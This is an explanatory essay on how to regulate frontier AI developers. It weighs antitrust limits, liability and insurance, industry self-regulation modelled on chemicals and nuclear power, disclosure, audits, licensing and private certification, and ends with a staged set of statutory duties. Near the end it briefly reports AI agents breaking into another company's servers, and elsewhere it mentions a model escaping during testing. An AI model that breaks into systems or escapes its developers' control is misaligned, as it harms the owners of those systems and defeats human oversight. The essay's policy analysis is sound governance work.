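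Protection from antitrust law is weaker if a legislature leaves the decision to the companies. California once required wine producers to set resale prices and then enforced those prices without reviewing them. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court held that this arrangement violated the Sherman Act because a state must actively supervise private restrictions on competition. A state law requiring AI developers to agree on a safe pace of development among themselves could fail for the same reason, so officials should set the tests and deadlines.

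Companies may also campaign together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways did not violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for laws that would hurt truckers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers suing the AI companies do not oppose their asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The four companies could therefore lawfully ask Congress to impose a three-month delay that they could not safely agree on themselves.

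## Choosing between pledges, liability, disclosure, audits and licences

Congress could impose a delay that AI companies cannot safely agree on among themselves. Its milder options are to make the companies publish more, send in auditors, or leave victims to sue. The choice depends largely on who can know how dangerous a model is.

### When lawsuits work

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the more common rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Strict liability makes the company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful.

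Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors to weigh when choosing between lawsuits after an accident and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know more about a danger than officials do. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, without officials having to tell it how. Frontier developers know their own models best, since they hold the weights, test results and training records, but even they understand the models poorly. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that nobody can explain scientifically how these systems work or predict which abilities will appear as they grow. Officials also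 know things that a single company doesn't, such as classified details about weapons and, if the law requires incident reports, what has gone wrong at its rivals.

A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. No company could pay for the harm of a pandemic, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion claim would exhaust the assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Start-ups are more likely to be judgment-proof because much of their value lies in ideas and in employees who can leave.

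Victims also have to find out who harmed them and prove it. A hospital might never learn which model its attackers used. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, adds that negligence is very hard to prove when the technology is poorly understood, and that courts are unlikely to blame a company for following standard industry practice. In theory, a court can make up for the cases victims never bring by raising damages, charging four times the harm if one victim in four succeeds, but this doesn't help when the company can't pay even for the original harm.

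Lawsuits cost nothing until someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year. But *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that, once someone sues, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar the victim receives. For frontier AI, the difference in administrative costs matters little because there are so few companies to supervise. Suppose an agency costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.99%. It would prevent $500 million in expected harm each year, five times its budget.

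The answer therefore depends on the size of the harm. A shop owner who has to close for a day because a model gave her faulty code knows whom to blame, and the developer can pay for the damage. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, the developer cannot pay for the damage and the victims may never trace the cause. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best.

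### A precaution that a company would skip

Strict liability works less well when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer spends *x* on safety, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, and the accident would do harm *h*. The expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay in full bears exactly that cost, so the spending that is cheapest for it is also best for society. A developer worth only *A*, where *A* is less than *h*, bears *x + p(x)A* and will spend too little.

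A hypothetical developer is worth $500 billion. Its new model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, and a $10 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected liability of the developer | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The precaution is worth $25 billion to society and costs $10 billion, so the developer should take it. But the developer can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $2.5 billion. It therefore skips the precaution, even if its managers estimate the risk correctly and the courts work perfectly. It would break even only if it were worth $2 trillion.

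Limited liability is part of the reason. If creditors could also collect from the shareholders, and the shareholders had another $1.5 trillion between them, the amount at stake would reach that $2 trillion. But collecting from millions of savers would be slow and often unfair, since someone with a few shares in a pension fund has no say over safety tests. Shavell lists a more targeted remedy of also holding liable someone with control over the company, which for a developer could be a parent company or an investor with a seat on the board.

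Managers may still take the precaution for other reasons, such as protecting their reputations, but the threat of lawsuits alone would not make them do it.

### What insurance could change

A legislature could require developers to insure against catastrophes. If insurers charge more for riskier models, developers pay a yearly premium that reflects the risk of a remote disaster, and they can lower it by being careful.

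The available policies are too small to make the precaution worth its cost to the developer. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. At a fair price, this cover would cost the invented developer $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. Its saving from the precaution would rise from $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion, still far below the $10 billion cost. A developer worth only $2 billion would see its saving rise from $10 million to $110 million, a big change for a small company but still too little to cover the precaution. Trout likewise thinks insurance would do little about this problem at the largest developers, but expects it to counter other problems there, such as overconfidence and the race for market share.

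Insurers can monitor safety as well as charge premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its prices partly on the results. An AI insurer could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, since its rivals would benefit too.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research, thinks that if many companies had to buy about $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude the worst disasters and do little to prevent the rest. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bar them from using insurers they own. Insurers are unlikely to offer that much at first, so the developers would have to form a joint insurer, or the government would have to make existing insurers share the risk. In an earlier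 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout used nuclear power as the precedent.

Above the commercial limit, the government could act as the insurer and charge the premium. A fair premium to cover the full $5 trillion of harm would be $50 billion, or $25 billion with the precaution, so the developer would choose to spend the $10 billion on it. But to set that premium, officials would have to know that the chance of the harm was 1% and not 0.1%, so they would need almost as much knowledge as they would to issue a licence.

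### Two industries that wrote their own rules

Pledges could make up for weak liability if companies held one another to them. Other dangerous industries have tried this, with very different results.

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 to improve the industry's reputation, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Five years earlier, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its first decade, the programme required no outside checks on whether members followed the codes and had no set penalty for breaking them.

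King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the best-known test of the programme, compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the sample contained 1,500 companies and that the comparison allowed for each plant's size and products. Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). When other economists later weighted air pollution by toxicity, several versions of their analysis found that members' plants did 7% to 9% worse than comparable plants outside the programme.

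These comparisons cannot prove that membership made any company worse, because companies chose whether to join, and some may have joined because they had bad records and wanted better publicity. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A company that breaks the code keeps all the money it saves but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with the other members.

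Nuclear power has a better record. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up what became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, which sends experienced plant staff to inspect each reactor and grade it against standards its members helped write.

According to James Ellis, a former head of INPO, the typical reactor went from being able to produce about 63% of its maximum output to 92%, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none. Nobody can say how much of this INPO achieved, because there are no non-members to compare with and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. Ellis calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

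INPO also always worked alongside a government regulator. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that the industry had not meant it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses reactors, inspects them and can close them. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. While the reactors were shut down, INPO told the owner's board that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

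Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks utilities took INPO seriously because of insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if one reactor causes more damage than its own policy covers, the owners of all the others must help to pay. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is a good explanation, but the shared insurance was itself created by law, and the explanation doesn't show that the utilities could have done without the NRC, whose closure order got Peach Bottom's owner to act.

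A regulator can also come to rely on the industry's own body. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. After the BP oil spill prompted interest in an offshore drilling equivalent of INPO, the co-chair of the presidential commission said that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

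AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities in that there are few of them and one company's disaster would hurt them all. But most utilities could share their mistakes freely because they did not compete for customers, while AI developers compete fiercely. AI developers also have no shared insurance, and no statute gives an American regulator clear power to shut down a model. Their pledges therefore currently look more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme.

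### Disclosure and registration

Disclosure laws make companies publish what they know and rely on other people to react. Customers can switch to another product, investors can sell their shares, and legislators can write better laws.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom consulted after he vetoed SB 1047, makes the fullest case for starting with disclosure. It found that AI companies are systematically opaque about matters such as the source of their data, their safety practices and the effects of their models after release. Legislators need this information to write sensible rules, so the report recommends laws that produce evidence. Besides publication, it favours legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. Officials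 could pass some of those harm reports to agencies that already have the power to act, without creating a new AI regulator.

The experts also say government should not wait for a disaster before acting. They count modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. This is reasonable for a rare but very large risk, although people can still disagree widely about whose model is right.

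Disclosure works only when readers understand what is disclosed, care about it and can act on it. The hypothetical developer's precaution would cost it $7.5 billion more than it would save, so having to publish its decision would change that decision only if it expected to lose more than $7.5 billion in business. Most of the people at risk from an engineered epidemic are not its customers, so they have no business to withdraw.

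Some information is also too sensitive to publish. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose their size, training data, test results and known dangers. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register. But businesses could buy only registered models, just as employers may hire only people who are legally allowed to work. Officials would not need to approve every release, but if a serious danger emerged, they could suspend a model's registration, and buyers would have to stop using it. A suspension would be least effective for models whose weights anyone can download, since people who already had a copy could ignore it.

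### Independent audits

An audit tests whether what a company says is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that objected to parts of the FRONTIER Act, wants auditors to check both developers' general safety practices and particular systems. ARI notes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent market for this work exists yet, so it would have the government do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. Illinois instead chose to rely on private auditors from the start.

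Auditors need access to records, enough skill to understand them, and a standard that the company did not write. They also need financial independence, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to overlook problems. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution. For half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but auditors chosen and paid by AI developers have the same conflict of interest. A legislature that adopts Duty 3 should have an agency assign the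 auditors and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute.

### Licences

Licensing requires a developer to show that its model is safe enough before anyone can use it. In the invented example, the agency would refuse to approve the model until the developer had spent the $10 billion. This requirement would apply even if the developer could not pay for a disaster or victims could not trace the harm to it.

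Licensing has had some support from AI companies themselves. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the idea to a driving test. *Certified Safe* argues that approval rules would give companies a reason to invent better safety methods, whereas liability rewards them only for doing what everyone else does. ARI does not call its own plan licensing, but the plan would similarly require developers to pass a substantive evaluation before releasing a model to the public. ARI also says that the Trump administration created "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" in June 2026, when it held back Anthropic and OpenAI models.

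Licensing is the hardest of these options for officials to administer. They need a test that predicts harm, a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and enough skilled staff to answer quickly. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would prevent a disaster that would do $2.5 trillion in damage. If the agency thinks the chance of disaster is 1% when it is really 0.1%, it requires the precaution and wastes $7.5 billion, because the expected harm prevented is only $2.5 billion. If it thinks the chance is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it licenses the model without the precaution and allows $25 billion in expected harm that could have been prevented. Nobody can yet reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

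### Regulating the company instead of the model

Laws written for frontier AI usually apply once a model passes a computing threshold. Under entity-based regulation, the rules instead depend on features of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers this approach because companies now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Several computing thresholds also missed the first reasoning models, which were among the most capable. Rules for the whole company would also cover its internal models, security and management. The FRONTIER Act moves towards this approach with a spending test.

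This approach determines which developers must comply, but a legislature still has to decide what they must do. It also requires reliable accounts for each developer and its related companies, so that a developer can't hide its spending in a subsidiary.

Entity-based rules fail when a small company builds something dangerous. Ball estimates that an expensive ability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A dangerous ability that costs $1 billion to develop now might cost $10 million in two years, which many companies below the spending threshold could afford. The rules therefore give society early warning of new dangers but little control over them once they spread.

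### Private certification with protection from lawsuits

Ball distrusts both a central regulator and the courts. He argues that a single agency would be slow to adopt new technology, underfunded and open to pressure from every profession that AI threatens. He also argues that lawsuits would let juries without technical knowledge write the first safety standards, and that plaintiffs would tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a start-up built a reckless AI agent on Anthropic's model, victims might sue Anthropic even if it had done little wrong.

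He proposes a voluntary system. The government would license several private bodies, each of which would write technical standards and audit the developers that chose to join it. A certified developer could not be sued in tort, the branch of law that covers most injuries, when someone else misused its model. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping during testing.

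Competition between the private bodies should keep costs down and encourage new methods, but developers might all choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the government could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection at once. A careful company would therefore have good reason to avoid a certifier that accepted careless ones.

ARI rejects the central bargain and argues that following federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. It also wants the government to set the standards and make them compulsory. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, is much closer to Ball. It argues that private rule-makers who must compete for trust will write better rules, and offers credit-rating agencies as a model. That is a poor example, because those agencies were paid by the banks selling mortgage securities and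 gave top ratings to many that collapsed before the financial crisis of 2008.

Ball's plan would probably work better for ordinary fraud and hacking than for catastrophes, because a voluntary bargain can secure only precautions that cost developers less than the lawsuits they would avoid. Suppose the invented developer's entire risk comes from misuse by customers. Protection from lawsuits is then worth at most its expected liability of $5 billion, so if a certifier demanded the $10 billion precaution, the developer would do better to stay out. Ball allows that legislators could end the protection above a certain level of damage, but that would give the developer even less reason to join.

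### Objections to binding rules

Rules can go out of date before they take effect, as the missed reasoning models show. A statute that named today's best safety test would soon be outdated too. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the details to something easier to change, as the EU does with its code and California with its yearly review. A duty to report accidents needs little updating. The objection is strongest against licences, because an agency with an outdated test would either block safe models or approve dangerous ones.

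Officials also know less than the companies they supervise. Ball says that regulators in complex technical fields struggle not to defer to companies' expertise, though he concedes that the British and American AI institutes have by most accounts hired good people. This gap in knowledge is a reason to require reports, registration or audits, because an agency that relies on pledges learns only what companies choose to tell it.

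Large companies may also shape the rules to keep out rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle calls alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from a rule "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales in American towns on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applies the theory to Altman's call for licensing, which might have let OpenAI help write standards for everyone else. R Street adds that competition has helped cut prices for models of a given quality by about 80% since 2023, so keeping out new companies would be expensive for customers.

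This is a serious argument against a costly licence that every newcomer must obtain. It is weaker against duties that begin at $500 million in revenue, since those fall on established companies and spare their smaller rivals. The companies' behaviour is also mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and Ball observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. Voluntary arrangements are no safer from company influence, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord that Meta then signed.

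Critics say that strict rules at home will let countries that do not follow them take the lead. Ball thinks every month matters in the competition with China and sees no path at present to a global system. The strength of this objection depends on the duty. Filing a report within 72 hours does not slow research, and a company can keep working during an audit, but a developer could lose its lead if a licence took six months. A country can also apply the same rules to foreign models sold in its market, and under Hadfield's registry, business customers would have to check that a model is registered. It cannot stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous model, but accidents at its own companies may still do most of their damage at home.

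Finally, an agency that can refuse a licence has power over what may become the most important technology in the economy. A president could use it to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised him, or to demand that models give politically convenient answers. This danger exists under current law too, since the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June without any licensing statute. A statute with fixed criteria, deadlines and review by a judge would limit what officials could do. But it would also make refusals routine, and people get used to powers that officials use regularly. This is the best reason to hold off on licensing until there is strong evidence that weaker rules have failed.

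### How much each duty asks regulators to know

Based on Shavell's condition about knowledge, a legislature can start the sample statute with the duties that officials can enforce now, then use what officials learn to decide whether to go further.

| Duty | What officials have to know | Evidence that would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1: publish and follow a safety framework | What the company promised and whether it did it | Serious failures that no promise covered |
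| 2: report incidents within 72 hours | Which events matter and which are urgent | Reports or frameworks that turn out to be false or incomplete |
| 3: pass an annual audit | What a good audit covers and who is able to do one | Companies that pass their audits and still release dangerous models, and tests that can identify those models in advance |
| 4: obtain a licence before release | How dangerous a model is before anyone uses it, and how much danger to accept | None, as this is the last step; refusals that prevented little harm would justify going back to Duty 3 |

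There is already a strong case for requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the government promptly, in addition to any duties based on their own safety frameworks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, officials needed to hear about it quickly, whatever OpenAI's framework said.

There is also enough evidence to add Duty 3. In the dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the public had to rely almost entirely on the company's own account. California's suit against the company raises similar questions about its internal policies. An auditor could have settled these questions sooner, whoever wins the suit. If several years of audits found nothing that companies had not already reported, legislators could require them less often.

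Duty 4 needs two kinds of evidence. The first is a pattern of companies following their frameworks, passing their audits and still coming close to disaster, which would mean that the danger levels they set themselves are too lax. Near misses have to count because waiting for a full-scale catastrophe may be too late. The second is a test that works, such as one in which two groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory steps that resemble making a pathogen, one group with a model's help and the other without. If 30% of the first group succeed and only 10% of the second, the model has tripled the success rate.

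The voluntary federal review could help show whether such tests predict real harm. Officials could record what they expect of each model before its release and compare that with what happens over the following year. They could publish how often they were right without revealing the classified tests. If they can't tell the dangerous models from the safe ones, requiring a licence would delay both without making anyone much safer.

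Officials would find it easier to use an emergency power to suspend a particular model than to run a general licensing system, because they would need evidence about only one model that had already caused alarm. The FRONTIER Act contains such a power, and Hadfield's registry would provide a way to enforce it. A legislature could reasonably add the power to Duties 1 to 3 now, with prompt review by a judge, and wait for better tests before requiring approval for every release.
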